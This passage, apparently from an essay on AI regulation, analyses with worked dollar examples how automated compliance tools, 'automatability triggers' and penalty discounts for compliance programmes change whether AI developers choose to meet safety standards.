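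Heyes describes a related argument by Scholz that people are more likely to comply when those around them do. Regulators might therefore do better with occasional bursts of intensive enforcement than with constant low-level enforcement. A regulator that keeps a strict standard could enforce it intensively when it takes effect, before developers conclude that violations are normal.

### Automated compliance

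All these approaches take the cost of compliance largely as given, but AI may reduce it. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little human help. These tasks include testing models for dangerous abilities, looking for security flaws, monitoring incidents and filing reports.

Suppose a developer faces an expected penalty of $15 million. Meeting the weak standard would cost it $10 million and meeting the strict one would cost $25 million, so it complies only with the weak one. If AI cuts the cost of meeting the strict standard to $14 million, the developer will comply with that one too. If the same is true of all five developers, the regulator can tighten the standard and reduce total risk from 2.5% to 0.5% without raising the penalty.

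The risk is that the regulator tightens the standard before costs have fallen. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose "automatability triggers", which delay a rule until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their illustration is a ban on exporting certain models that would make it substantially easier or cheaper for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. The ban would begin one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could:

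- identify the models covered by the ban, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%
- evaluate each model for no more than $10,000
- produce a summary that people can easily check.

The system would also have to be available to every regulated firm on fair terms. Unlike a tier based on size, this kind of trigger limits costs for small firms as well as large ones.

The rule may take effect too late, however, because AI could become dangerous before it can automate the tests. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this and say that the case for a trigger depends on whether policymakers are more worried about regulating too early or too late. They also argue that a trigger would encourage companies to build compliance tools by promising a market for them. That is plausible for independent suppliers, but a large developer that wanted to avoid the rule would have reason not to build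 the tool that activates it. A legislature could limit the delay by setting a date on which the rule takes effect anyway.

### Cheap paperwork and cheap safety

O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as preparing reports, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product. The strict standard costs the developer $25 million, and the expected penalty for violating it is $15 million. If $15 million of the cost is administrative, automating all of that work lowers the cost to $10 million, and the developer complies. If only $5 million is administrative, the cost falls to $20 million, and the developer still violates the standard.

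AI may also automate some of the substantive work, including parts of cybersecurity and of training models to behave as intended. But an AI agent can't guard a data centre, some tests require people, and automation can't shorten a mandatory wait. If delaying a release costs $5 million a day, a six-month wait costs about $900 million however cheap the paperwork becomes. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore expect larger remaining costs than the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who argues that AI will bring the cost of compliance close to zero.

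Regulators can make violations more attractive by rewarding paperwork that is easy to produce. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show that reducing penalties for companies that have compliance programmes or report themselves can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable.

Suppose skipping safety work saves a developer $20 million and the expected penalty is $22 million, so it complies. The regulator then offers a 30% discount on penalties to any developer with a compliance programme, which lowers the expected penalty to $15.4 million. If the programme costs $6 million, violating costs $21.4 million in total, which is still more than the $20 million saved, so the developer does the safety work. If AI cuts the programme's cost to $1 million, violating costs only $16.4 million, so the developer skips the work.

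O'Keefe and Frazier suggest a similar reward for developers that properly use approved compliance tools. These developers might face fewer inspections or be presumed compliant unless the regulator shows otherwise. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny this protection to any developer that gave the tool misleading information or manipulated its results. To enforce that condition, the regulator would still need to inspect some developers independently of the tool, including some that had passed its checks.
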